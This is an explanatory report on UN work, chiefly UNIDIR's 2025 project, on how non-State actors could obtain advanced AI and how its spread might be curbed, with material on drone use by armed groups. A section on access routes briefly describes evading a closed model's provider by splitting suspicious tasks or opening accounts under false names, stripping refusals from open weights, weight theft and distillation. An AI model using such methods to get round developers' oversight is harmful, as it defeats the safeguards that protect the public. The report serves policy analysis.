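# UN research on how malicious actors could obtain advanced AI, and how its spread might be prevented

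## UNIDIR's project on AI proliferation and the terms it uses

AI proliferation is the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities to actors who may use them to threaten peace and security. The word "proliferation" comes from arms control, where it means the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as well as rifles and missiles, to States and groups that did not have them. One example of AI proliferation is an armed group that fits a shop-bought drone with software for following a vehicle. Another is an extremist cell that downloads a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text) and uses it to write malicious code.

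In August 2025 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) announced a research project on how malicious actors could gain access to AI and which policies could prevent it. The project is mostly about non-State actors, meaning persons or groups that do not act under the lawful authority of a State, such as an insurgent army or a gang that extorts money from hospitals by locking their computers.

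### An institute that advises

UNIDIR is based in Geneva. In a UNIDIR study of military AI, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) described it as a "voluntarily funded, autonomous institute within the United Nations". The institute's statute grants this autonomy. A Board of Trustees endorses its research agenda, and its Director reports to the General Assembly every year. The latest of these reports, the *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026), covers 2025, when the institute released 132 publications and held 175 events.

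Those publications are not binding. UNIDIR advises States, trains diplomats and hosts talks, and its ideas take effect only when governments adopt them. In 2025, for example, it was technical adviser to the governmental experts on the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which States report their weapons transfers. Its research on small uncrewed armed vessels led to a proposal to change what the Register covers, but States decide whether to accept it. UNIDIR also briefed the Security Council twice that year, once about AI at an Arria-formula meeting, an informal gathering of Council members, so a project on AI proliferation can reach the people who make decisions.

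In 2025 UNIDIR received voluntary contributions from 44 donors, including all five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Governments that compete over AI therefore fund the same institute, which probably helps it bring them together. The project belongs to UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, which has its own supporters. In July 2025 Persi Paoli and colleagues listed them as Czechia, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, the Republic of Korea, Switzerland and Microsoft. Microsoft sells AI services, and the project's plan includes recommendations to industry. Readers of those recommendations would want to know about this funding, though there is no public sign that it has influenced the work.

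### Two questions, two phases

UNIDIR published the plan, *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence*, on 18 August 2025. Each of the two questions has its own phase. Phase I, from 2025 into 2026, deals with access. The researchers intend to map the main pathways by which non-State actors could repurpose, access, develop or misuse AI.

Phase II, which UNIDIR scheduled for 2026, deals with policy. The researchers intend to evaluate how well existing non-proliferation and arms control frameworks work within and between countries, including export control policies and arrangements for States to exchange information. They plan to pay close attention to gaps in compliance, national law enforcement and jurisdiction. For example, if a developer in one country releases a model, a company in another rents out the computer that runs it, and the person who misuses it lives in a third,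 it may be unclear which police force should act and under whose law. At the end of the phase, UNIDIR wants to offer concrete recommendations to national policymakers, multilateral institutions and companies.

The plan is slightly inconsistent about whom it covers. Its opening question concerns "malicious actors", which could include hostile governments, but the description of phase I mentions only non-State actors. The difference matters for the policy phase, because a rule that keeps advanced chips from a rival army may have no effect on a small group with a laptop and a few hobby drones.

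UNIDIR started the project because it found the existing debate about AI proliferation too narrow. Diplomats had already raised the concern in the 2019 Guiding Principles on lethal autonomous weapons and in a General Assembly resolution of December 2024, but UNIDIR wrote that the risks remain underexplored and "somewhat simplified to imply diversion of autonomous weapons to non-State groups". An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diversion is the passing of a lawfully made or sold item to an unauthorised user or use, as when a militia obtains rifles from an army depot. In the simplified scenario, then, terrorists get hold of an army's finished AI weapon. This leaves out a language model that was never a weapon and that anyone can obtain without diversion, because its developer put it on the internet.

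The complaint has some outside support. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, observed in its yearbook's review of 2025 that policymakers had historically approached military AI through autonomous weapons, and that since 2023 they had given more attention to AI in the military domain as a whole. But even this broader debate can leave out how AI reaches people outside armies, which is UNIDIR's concern, so the complaint still seems fair on that point.

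The 2025 project also built on UNIDIR's own earlier research. *AI and International Security* (2023) classified the risks of AI for international peace and security, as groundwork for confidence-building measures between States. The primer *Large Language Models and International Security* (2024) briefly describes how people could use or misuse language models, and notes that each case could merit an in-depth study. The 2025 project undertakes such a study for one kind of misuse.

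UNIDIR examines two specific uses of AI because it argues that a broad analysis of a general-purpose technology gives incomplete conclusions, as each use has its own proliferation risks. The first case is autonomous weapons, particularly commercial drones or other unmanned vehicles refitted for combat. The second is the malicious use of large language models, with a focus on open-source ones. The considerations UNIDIR lists (compute, data, talent, scalability and cost) apply differently to the two. For example, a group that wants a hundred armed drones must buy and assemble a hundred airframes and batteries, whereas a hundred copies of a language model require only one download and some disk space, though the group may struggle to find enough computers to run them all at once. A policy that limits the spread of armed drones may therefore not work for language models, and a study of AI in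 general could easily miss this.

UNIDIR presented the project in New York on 28 October 2025, at a side event to the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. The agenda for the 75-minute event, *Artificial intelligence proliferation* (2025), began with what proliferation means for AI and how to evaluate the risk, then briefly covered the two cases. The organisers seem not to have regarded the word's meaning as settled, since they put it on the agenda. UNIDIR's page for the event gives this agenda but no findings.

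### What UNIDIR has published

As of 25 November 2026, UNIDIR's list of publications had no title on AI proliferation among its entries from 4 November 2025 to 23 November 2026. The list gives the programme behind each publication but not the project, so some of the project's work may have gone into a report with another name. A few titles cover related subjects. UNIDIR's Conventional Weapons Programme published a study of drone use by armed groups in Myanmar in January 2026. The Security and Technology Programme published a study of electronic warfare and drones in October and *Agentic AI and International Security* (2026), on AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, in November. The list does not link any of them to the project. The project is also absent from the technology work of 2025 described in the Director's report.

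AI proliferation is still on UNIDIR's agenda. On 17 June 2026 the institute opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which now houses all its AI work. In the launch interview, *A new home for AI governance* (2026), Giacomo Persi Paoli, head of the Security and Technology Programme, named "risks linked to proliferation" among the centre's first research priorities. UNIDIR also lists counter-proliferation among the centre's topics.

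At a press conference in New York on 20 October 2026, UNIDIR's Director, Robin Geiss, announced work on the misuse of AI by armed groups. News reports differ on what form it will take. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) describes it as a separate initiative. WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026) and dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare* describe it as one of three areas for a new forum of governments, companies and researchers, which UNIDIR planned to launch two days later. UA.News' *UNIDIR director warns machine warfare is approaching*, which relays the Turkish agency Anadolu, says that week's initiatives aim to find gaps and propose practical national and international measures without restricting the peaceful use of AI. This sounds very much like phase II of the 2025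 project, but none of the four reports links the two.

According to ETV Bharat, Geiss also told the journalists that armed groups already use AI to support the planning, execution and logistics of their operations. The reports give no examples, so this is best read as the Director's assessment rather than a finding of the project. UNIDIR has made public only the project's two questions and its method for answering them.

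### Words for prevention and for what comes after it

Non-proliferation means rules and controls meant to stop a dangerous capability from spreading. The best-known tool is export control, meaning laws that require a licence before listed goods, software or technology leave a country. For example, a manufacturer may have to tell its government who the buyer is and wait for permission before shipping advanced AI chips abroad.

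Counter-proliferation means measures against spread that is already under way, as when police close a workshop that turns hobby drones into bombers. UNIDIR uses this term for the policy recommendations it wants to make, even though many of the frameworks it plans to evaluate are for non-proliferation. The plan does not discuss this choice, which could be read as an admission that some AI has already spread too far for prevention, though that may read too much into the word.

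Either kind of measure is awkward to apply to a dual-use item, meaning one with both civilian and military or harmful uses. Software that recognises lorries in aerial photographs can help a port authority count its traffic or help a gunner find a convoy. Banning the software would take it away from both, so a regulator has to look at the buyer or the use, which is usually harder than looking at the item itself.

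Two further terms apply around and after a capability's arrival. Staged access means giving a capability first, or only, to vetted users. If a new model is very good at finding flaws in software, its developer might let engineers at banks and power companies use it some months before the public, so they can fix the flaws it finds. Resilience is a society's ability to prevent or absorb harm after a capability has spread. For example, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can recover from an attack no matter which model the attackers had.

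How much effort any of these measures deserves depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available tools. People tend to forget this comparison when they see a chatbot give a frightening answer. Suppose that a group of novices with a search engine and textbooks completes an average of two steps of a dangerous ten-step procedure, and that a similar group that also has a language model completes five. The uplift is three steps. If both groups complete five, the uplift on this procedure is zero, even though the model's answers may be just as alarming, and a rule that kept the model from the novices would have prevented nothing.

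### The AI value chain

UNIDIR describes AI as resting on a vast and decentralised ecosystem of software, hardware and talent with many points of entry. It proposes to break down AI's value chain, the series of inputs and steps that ends in a finished product, to find the pathways by which malicious actors could obtain the technology. It has not published the result. A rough version of the chain has five links (data, compute, talent, models and applications), and an outsider can get in at any of them.

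Data are the examples an AI system learns from. A group that wants a program to recognise one type of armoured vehicle can gather pictures of it from news footage and social media, label them by hand and train the program on them. This step would be very hard to stop because the pictures are public and labelling them takes only patience.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. It can come from a single graphics card in a gaming computer or from tens of thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. An outsider can buy hardware through a front company or rent time from a cloud provider under a false name. Large amounts are difficult to hide because they are expensive and use a lot of electricity, but small amounts look like ordinary use.

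Talent means people who know how to do the work. An armed group may recruit an engineer who believes in its cause, or hire a freelancer online who never learns who the client is. Free courses teach much of what else people need to know. Good tools also reduce the talent a task requires, because a strong model can do part of an engineer's work. This is one reason the links are hard to treat separately.

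Models are the trained systems themselves. Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. A toy model that estimates the price of a flat from its floor area could have a single weight, such as 4,000 euros per square metre. A large language model has billions of weights, which also turn an input into an output, but no single one has such a simple meaning. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama models, are those whose weights anyone may download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others use the model through an account, as ChatGPT customers do.

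Applications are products that contain a model, and an outsider can obtain them simply by being a customer. Examples include a camera drone that keeps its owner in the frame and a phone app that translates speech.

Acquiring AI earlier in the chain takes more work but gives more control. Someone who starts with data and compute has to build everything else, but controls all of it. Someone who buys an application gets years of other people's work for the price of the product, but also gets the maker's restrictions, such as software that stops a drone from taking off near an airport. Weights fall in between and are especially attractive, because the developer has already paid for the expensive training and whoever holds the file can alter it, including the parts that make the model refuse harmful requests. This partly explains why so much of the debate about AI proliferation is about weights.

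### Four routes to a capability

A non-State actor has about four practical ways to obtain advanced AI. This classification is not UNIDIR's, and UNIDIR may well divide them differently if it publishes its own.

One route is to adapt a commercial product. A group can make a weapon without buying from an arms manufacturer by taking a drone that hobbyists or farmers use and adding a release mechanism or a small computer with recognition software. Modifying the drone takes most of the skill. The seller may have broken no law and may not know what happened to the drone.

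Another way to obtain advanced AI is to download open weights. The developer has already published the file, so the user doesn't need to steal it or deceive anyone, and can then run the model on a private machine that no company monitors. UNIDIR's announcement uses the term "open-source models" for these, but "open-weight" is more exact because many developers who release the weights withhold the training data and training code.

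A third possibility is to use a closed model through an account. The model runs on the developer's computers, and the user receives only its answers. This is the easiest way to reach the strongest models, but it also leaves the user most exposed, because the developer can read the requests, refuse them and close the account. People who misuse a model this way therefore try to disguise what they are doing. They may divide a suspicious task into harmless-looking pieces or open many accounts under invented names.

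The remaining route is to steal or copy a closed model. Theft means taking the model's weights, either by breaking into the developer's network or with an employee's help. A model can also be copied without a break-in through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. For example, someone could ask a closed model a hundred thousand questions and train a smaller model on the answers. The new model is usually weaker than the original, but it has its own weights, so its owner can run it outside the original developer's control.

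UNIDIR's two announced cases match the adapted product and the open-weight download. The cases as UNIDIR described them don't cover accounts, distillation or theft, although the broader plan doesn't exclude these. The plan also includes a possibility missing from the four routes, that a non-State actor might develop AI from scratch. This seems far-fetched for a leading language model, given the compute that training takes. It is quite feasible for something small, such as a program that recognises vehicles, but most builders would find it easier to start from a model that somebody else has released, which is the download route.

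Real cases may mix the routes. A group could ask a closed chatbot for help with code, combine the code with an open-weight vision model, and mount the system on a commercial drone. A control on any one of these would slow the group only if it could not find a substitute.

### Why a file spreads differently from a weapon

A thief can copy a company's model weights without removing the originals, so the company may not notice the theft. When an army loses a rifle, by contrast, it has one fewer, and somebody will notice at the next count. Most of the differences between the spread of files and the spread of arms follow from this.

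The plainest difference between conventional weapons and AI models is that models can be copied. A rifle that changes hands ten times is still one rifle with one holder. If one person has a model file, and each holder gives a copy to one new person every week, the number of holders doubles weekly and reaches 1,024 after ten weeks, at almost no cost. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. It fits on a portable drive the size of a matchbox, or can be sent abroad over an ordinary internet connection without a customs check.

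The usual tools of arms control are designed for objects that are in one place at a time. Officials can trace guns by serial number, count them in storage, search for them at borders, and buy them back and melt them down after a war. A copy of a file has no serial number unless somebody adds one, and a seller who hands it back can keep another copy. A developer who regrets publishing a model can remove the download page, but this doesn't affect copies that people have already made. The developer of an open-weight model therefore gives up full control by releasing it. The developer of a closed model can keep changing the rules for as long as the weights stay secret, for example by blocking a dangerous kind of request that it previously allowed.

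This contrast has limits. A file does nothing until a computer runs it, and the 140 gigabytes have to fit into the memory of fairly expensive chips. Engineers can shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, usually at some loss of quality. At half a byte per weight, the same model needs 35 gigabytes. Serving thousands of users at once, or training the model further on a large scale, takes much more hardware than a single run. Causing physical harm also still requires physical materials. A language model can describe how to arm a drone, but someone must obtain the explosive. Unlike text, explosives are controlled through serial numbers, licensed dealers and guarded stores.

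A copied model also does not improve unless its holder has the compute and skill to improve it, while developers keep producing better models that defenders can use. This lag helps defenders less if the copied model was already capable enough to cause the harm in question. A model that could already guide a novice through a dangerous procedure does not become safer when a better one comes out. The lag helps more where attack and defence compete, as with breaking into computers and repairing them, though how much depends on how early defenders get the newer model and how quickly they act on what it finds.

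## Other UN bodies and what their studies have found

Several other UN bodies work on the misuse of AI. Some study crime or terrorism, some organise talks, and in two of them governments vote. Although their texts are often worded similarly, a government may ignore a research institute's warning but must obey an order from the Security Council.

### Who can study, recommend and bind

The United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), based in Turin, does research and trains officials, as UNIDIR does. Police forces and ministries are not obliged to follow its advice. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism helps governments carry out the counter-terrorism policies that States have agreed on, and its Counter-Terrorism Centre runs training and publishes studies. The Office for Disarmament Affairs supports negotiations on weapons by organising meetings and preparing documents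 for diplomats.

The newest body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members assess evidence about the technology for governments, but they don't recommend policy and have no power to impose it. AP (2026) reported that the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates for three-year terms, and that the General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

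All 193 member States have a vote in the General Assembly. Its resolutions on security are recommendations, but it can also ask the Secretary-General to write a report or hold a meeting. Every State also sits on the First Committee, which debates and votes on disarmament drafts each autumn before the full Assembly votes on them. The two counts often differ slightly.

Only the Security Council can impose obligations on every member State. In 2004, its resolution 1540 required all of them to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-State actors. The Council has 15 members, and any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

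| Body | Work on the misuse of AI | Power over States |
|---|---|---|
| UNICRI | Research on crime, training for officials | None (advises) |
| Office of Counter-Terrorism | Studies, training, help for governments | None (advises and assists) |
| Office for Disarmament Affairs | Meetings, support for negotiations | None (serves the negotiators) |
| Scientific Panel on AI | Assessment of evidence | None (informs) |
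| General Assembly and First Committee | Resolutions, requests for reports and meetings | Recommends |
| Security Council | Resolutions on threats to peace | Can bind all members |

The Security Council seems unlikely to adopt general rules on AI soon, because the United States and China disagree about them and either country could veto a resolution. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that at the Council's meeting on AI in September 2026, the United States firmly opposed global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation.

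A narrower rule about armed groups might have better prospects, since no permanent member gains much when insurgents it opposes get better drones. There are small signs of common ground. Geiss, UNIDIR's Director, said in October that all five permanent members fund the institute's new AI centre, according to AP. He also pointed to a proposal for a channel through which China and the United States would alert each other to AI dangers. Neither is a commitment to legislate, and the permanent members also disagree about which armed groups are terrorists.

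### The early studies and their predictions

In November 2020 UNICRI, Europol (the European Union's police agency) and the security company Trend Micro published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*. They combined desk research with a workshop for specialists from policing and industry, and separated how criminals already used AI from how they might use it later. The existing uses were fairly modest. The best known was deepfakes, fabricated recordings that show real people saying or doing things they never did. The researchers also found that people on criminal forums were interested in software for guessing passwords and solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs.

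They expected criminals to use AI in the future to deceive people on a large scale, choose ransomware victims more cleverly and fool face and voice recognition. These forecasts are informed speculation. The evidence on existing uses is also limited, because forum posts show what criminals discuss and what sellers claim, which may be quite different from what works. The study suggests that criminals seldom needed to build AI themselves when they could use tools that others had made.

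*Algorithms and Terrorism*, by UNICRI and the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre, followed in 2021. Some press coverage wrongly dates it to May 2025, which makes its forecast seem recent. The report used published sources and expert opinion to examine how terrorists might use AI in cyberattacks, physical attacks, fundraising and propaganda. It found no clear evidence that any terrorist organisation had used AI directly. It warned that they might because terrorists had been quick to adopt other new technologies and AI was becoming cheaper and easier to use. Those are reasonable grounds for a warning, but they do not show how many groups would succeed or how soon.

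Both studies came out before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so neither could draw on experience with a chatbot that anyone can use. UNIDIR's *AI and International Security* (2023) came later but had a different purpose. It divided the risks into two groups. One covers faults of the technology itself, such as unsafe or insecure systems and poor interaction between people and machines. The other covers dangers to global security, namely miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. This taxonomy helps diplomats agree on what they are talking about, but it has no measurements, so it can't show which risks are more likely.

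Several of the predictions about crime have come true. The Scientific Panel's first report, which UN News' *‘The science is here’* summarised in July 2026, includes documented cases of criminals using AI systems to assist in cyberattacks. Deepfakes have also been used in politics. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) describes a fake audio recording in which the pro-European candidate in Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election seemed to discuss how to rig the vote. The clip appeared just before the election, during the official silent period when parties are supposed to stay out of the media, and it went viral although he quickly denied that it was real. He lost to a candidate friendlier to Russia. Whether the recording changed the result is still disputed, and nobody has firmly established that Russia helped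 make it.

The 2020 study's prediction about ransomware is harder to check. In July 2025 the Secretary-General told the Assembly that attackers had hit hospitals and public transport with ransomware the year before, but the passage, in the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025), doesn't attribute those attacks to AI. Criminals ran profitable ransomware schemes long before language models, so more attacks would not by themselves prove the prediction right.

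There is less public evidence about terrorism. If Geiss is right that armed groups already use AI in their operations, the situation has changed since 2021, when UNICRI found no clear case. The more dramatic ideas from 2021, such as turning self-driving cars into weapons, still seem hypothetical.

### What the recent assessments add

Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink wrote their report for a joint project of SIPRI and the Office for Disarmament Affairs, with funding from the European Union. They state that the views in it are their own and not those of either institution, so it is not a UN finding. The project included 24 events between 2022 and 2025, among them six closed meetings with companies and seven dialogues between people from different professions. More than 200 experts took part in the project.

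Boulanin and colleagues distinguish misuse, where somebody deliberately uses a technology for harm that its creators did not intend, from accidents and from "structural" risks, which are unintended harms to society as a whole. For example, a fraudster who clones a voice is misusing AI, while a general loss of trust in recordings is a structural risk. Controls on access mainly address misuse. They would do little about the loss of trust, because legal users also contribute to it.

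The report's most useful finding on AI proliferation is how differently developers handle the risk of misuse. The large AI companies routinely take measures against it, though they apply them inconsistently and disclose varying amounts about them. Small and medium-sized firms commonly told the researchers that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority and that they felt much less able to address them. Yet a small firm's product can be exactly what an armed group needs. A start-up that sells software for tracking animals from the air, for example, may have no one responsible for considering who else might use it.

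The paper concludes that voluntary effort will not be enough. It treats managing AI risks as a collective action problem, because a company that pays for careful checks bears the whole cost while its competitors share the safety benefits without paying. It recommends that governments set minimum standards and coordinate them internationally. It also recommends public facilities for independent testing and help for smaller firms.

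Their evidence is good on how the industry thinks but weaker on how often misuse happens. Meetings with experts show what those experts know and worry about, and people who agree to discuss AI and peace are probably more worried than most. The project also had experts rate their concern about different misuses from 0 to 5, but an expert might give a high score to a misuse because it is frightening, even if it isn't common. According to the report, the experts disagreed about how likely and how severe the dangers are.

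The Secretary-General's report of July 2025 covers a wider range of technology, from quantum computers to spacecraft. It is an overview that the UN updates for the Assembly, and it relies on other people's research, much of it UNIDIR's. It describes military AI systems as "increasingly attractive to both State and non-State actors". It then lists what some States have already tested or fielded, including drones that navigate by themselves or move in swarms, but gives no such list for non-State actors.

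The report is more definite about uncrewed vehicles, which both State and non-State actors use. The Secretary-General identified a trend towards improvised aircraft, which people make by modifying commercial models or printing some of the parts. He also wrote that electronic jamming is leading drone makers to add AI, because a drone that can steer itself depends less on a radio link. Groups that improvise drones have the same reason to want this software, though he doesn't claim that any of them has it.

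The Secretary-General described two separate concerns in biology. AI design tools may help people develop harmful agents that evade existing safeguards, particularly export controls. These controls usually rely on lists of known dangerous organisms and toxins, which may not cover a new agent. Language models may help people find information and materials, and may reduce the expertise that a biological weapon requires. The report rightly presents these concerns as possibilities. It cites early risk assessments by AI companies and government institutes but adds no experiment of its own.

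The Scientific Panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights, so malicious use is a small part of it. According to UN News' summary, the panel found that advanced capabilities may allow novices to use AI maliciously in fields such as fraud and disinformation. This is a judgement about what could happen, whereas the panel's finding on criminals and cyberattacks is based on documented cases. The summary includes no measurement of how much AI helps malicious users.

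The panel also cites estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, and that companies from the two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. An armed group would have to get such a model from someone else, so the decisions of a few companies in these two countries are unusually important for controlling access.

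Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, went further when he presented the report. He said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as it became more capable, "either on its own or due to malicious users". His statement is not a forecast of catastrophe, but it is a reason to prepare for harm before there is proof of it. The Secretary-General made the same point more bluntly when he told governments not to wait.

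### The General Assembly on military AI

In December 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, led by the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea. The First Committee had approved the draft in November by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia voted against it.

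The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) mentions non-State actors once, in the preamble, where States explain why they are acting. The preamble lists "proliferation to non-State actors" as a concern alongside an arms race, miscalculation and escalation. UNIDIR had listed similar dangers the year before. The nine numbered paragraphs, which contain what States decided to do, encourage them to study the effects of military AI, exchange views and share knowledge with developing countries. These paragraphs do not refer to non-State actors or ask for any specific action to address the risk of proliferation to them.

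A larger problem is that the resolution "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain", which is the AI that non-State actors can most easily get. Because the resolution does not define the military domain, it could fairly be read to cover a hobby drone once an armed group puts a bomb on it. But a government's best chance to intervene is often earlier, when the drone is sold or the software is released and both are still plainly civilian.

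Boulanin and colleagues note that diplomats largely left the weaponisation of civilian AI out of the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, because military uses were outside its scope. Meanwhile, the main talks on AI and security concentrated on what armies develop. Neither set of talks clearly covers an extremist who downloads a language model to write malicious code. UNIDIR chose this kind of misuse as one of the two cases in its project.

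The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, and he published them in a report in the summer of 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, calls it the first report on the subject by a UN Secretary-General. Besides the replies of States, the United Nations published contributions from bodies such as the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The report is a good record of what governments and organisations think, but it was not meant to investigate whether their fears are justified.

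In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a second resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi voted against it. The United States had not been among the opponents a year earlier. The main decision was to hold informal exchanges in Geneva about the Secretary-General's report and possible next steps. The Office for Disarmament Affairs was to write a summary, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

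The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants heard about systems that identify targets and systems that recommend actions to commanders. Many feared that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgement and lead to more civilian deaths. They considered options from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, but reached no consensus, and Russia rejected any binding measure. Klare does not mention armed groups obtaining AI. The subject may have come up in passing, but it was evidently not the meeting's focus.

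On 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted a third resolution. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reports that it received 171 votes in favour and provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. That sounds like a step up from informal exchanges, but how big a step depends on who attends and what they are allowed to decide. The United States argued in the committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. Supporters of international rules were already looking ahead to a non-UN summit on military AI in Nairobi in April 2027.

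The separate negotiations on autonomous weapons use slightly fuller language on proliferation. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, quotes a 2025 resolution that warns of proliferation "to unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". "Unauthorized recipients" is the broader term because it can also cover a government that receives weapons it was not supposed to have. But both phrases reflect the scenario that UNIDIR found too simple, in which a finished weapon reaches someone who should not have it.

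In October 2026, 163 States voted for a further resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. The following month, the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which most of these talks take place, agreed only to work on a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether its rules would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the convention decides by consensus, so any one country can block a decision.

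Also in November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft supporting the Scientific Panel and the UN's dialogue on AI governance. The vote was much closer, at 79 to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) gives 42. The draft excludes military uses. CNews reports that its sponsors want to widen developing countries' access to AI and keep a few companies and States from monopolising it. Brazil, China and India voted in favour, and the United States and the European Union objected.

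That vote shows a problem for anyone who proposes to restrict AI through the UN, although it was not about malicious actors. Many governments regard the concentration of AI in a few countries as the injustice to correct. They would scrutinize a rule that limited the release of model weights or the sale of chips, even if it were aimed only at terrorists, because it could also keep the technology from their own universities and companies.

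## Commercial drones adapted by armed groups

Armed groups have used small civilian drones for more than a decade, mainly to watch soldiers and film attacks, and more recently to drop explosives. UNIDIR chose refitted drones as its first case study of AI proliferation. They are easier to study than most forms of AI misuse because they leave behind wreckage, videos and casualties. But a person controlled most of the drones on record, although people often discuss them as if they were already autonomous weapons.

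### Piloted, automated and autonomous drones

A remote pilot watches the drone's camera feed and decides what the drone approaches and when it releases anything it carries. If jamming cuts the radio link, the pilot can no longer control either.

Many drones also have automated functions. A shop-bought model can hold its position in a breeze and fly home when its battery runs low. With better software, a drone can follow an object the pilot selects. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes a military example from 1 June 2025, when Ukraine sent 117 drones against Russian airbases. People chose the targets, but once a drone had locked on to one, it could finish the attack alone, even if it lost contact with its operator.

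An autonomous weapon also chooses its target. Soldiers might launch one towards a valley and leave it to attack any vehicle that its software classifies as a tank. Governments still disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. According to Bruun and colleagues, India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to require that a weapon identify, select and engage targets by itself, partly to avoid including guided missiles. New Zealand, the United Kingdom and most other countries in the debate say that selecting a target already includes identifying it. A drone that chases a lorry chosen by its pilot would probably not count as autonomous under either definition.

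There is ample evidence that armed groups have drones flown by remote pilots, with the automatic functions that manufacturers build into ordinary models. There is little evidence that they have anything more advanced. *The Use of Uncrewed Aerial Systems by Non-State Armed Groups* (Morais Figueiredo, 2024), a UNIDIR study of Africa, describes no case of a group with a weapon that chose its own targets. The *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), by the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) and Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons in war zones, treats AI in armed groups' drones as a future concern. It is unclear from the news reports of the UNIDIR Director's remarks on armed groups and AI whether any group had AI on a drone.

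When armed groups begin using drones that steer themselves for the last hundred metres, investigators could easily miss the change. From the ground, such a drone looks much like one flown by a skilled pilot, so investigators may have to recover the electronics to tell them apart.

### What armed groups in Africa have used

Morais Figueiredo compiled reported incidents from January 2018 to June 2023, using conflict databases, reports by UN investigators and think tanks, and news in English, French and Portuguese. She did not intend the count to be complete, since a drone that only watches a camp may go unreported. Groups that the Security Council lists as terrorist accounted for 53 per cent of the incidents, rebel groups for 12 per cent and private military companies for 9 per cent. The operator was unknown in the remaining 26 per cent.

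The groups mostly flew commercial quadcopters, small aircraft with four rotors. Surveillance and reconnaissance made up 43 per cent of the recorded uses. A rule against arming drones would not cover these uses, even though they made other weapons more deadly. In early 2022, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which operates around Lake Chad, reportedly used a drone to correct its mortar fire on a military base in Nigeria. In August of that year, another Islamic State affiliate reportedly used drones to gather intelligence and guide other weapons in an attack that killed 42 Malian soldiers.

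Morais Figueiredo concluded that no African group had yet succeeded in turning drones into weapons for strikes. Her chart lists 6 per cent of incidents as direct strikes, which seems to contradict this. The discrepancy may arise because the data include private military companies and doubtful cases. One doubtful case is a January 2023 drone attack, allegedly by rebels, on a reported base of the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company, in the Central African Republic. UN investigators thought it was probably a one-off.

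She also warned that the situation could change soon, because ISWAP and Al-Shabaab, the Somali group, were reportedly already testing drones for attacks. UNIDIR published her study in January 2024, and Lawfare dates ISWAP's first attack with an armed drone to December of that year. The magazine ADF reports that analysts recorded nearly 60 drone attacks by African insurgents in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024. JNIM, al-Qaida's branch in the Sahel, and the Azawad Liberation Front, another group based in Mali, carried out more than half of them. Some of the increase may reflect closer attention from analysts, but a near tripling in one year is probably mostly real.

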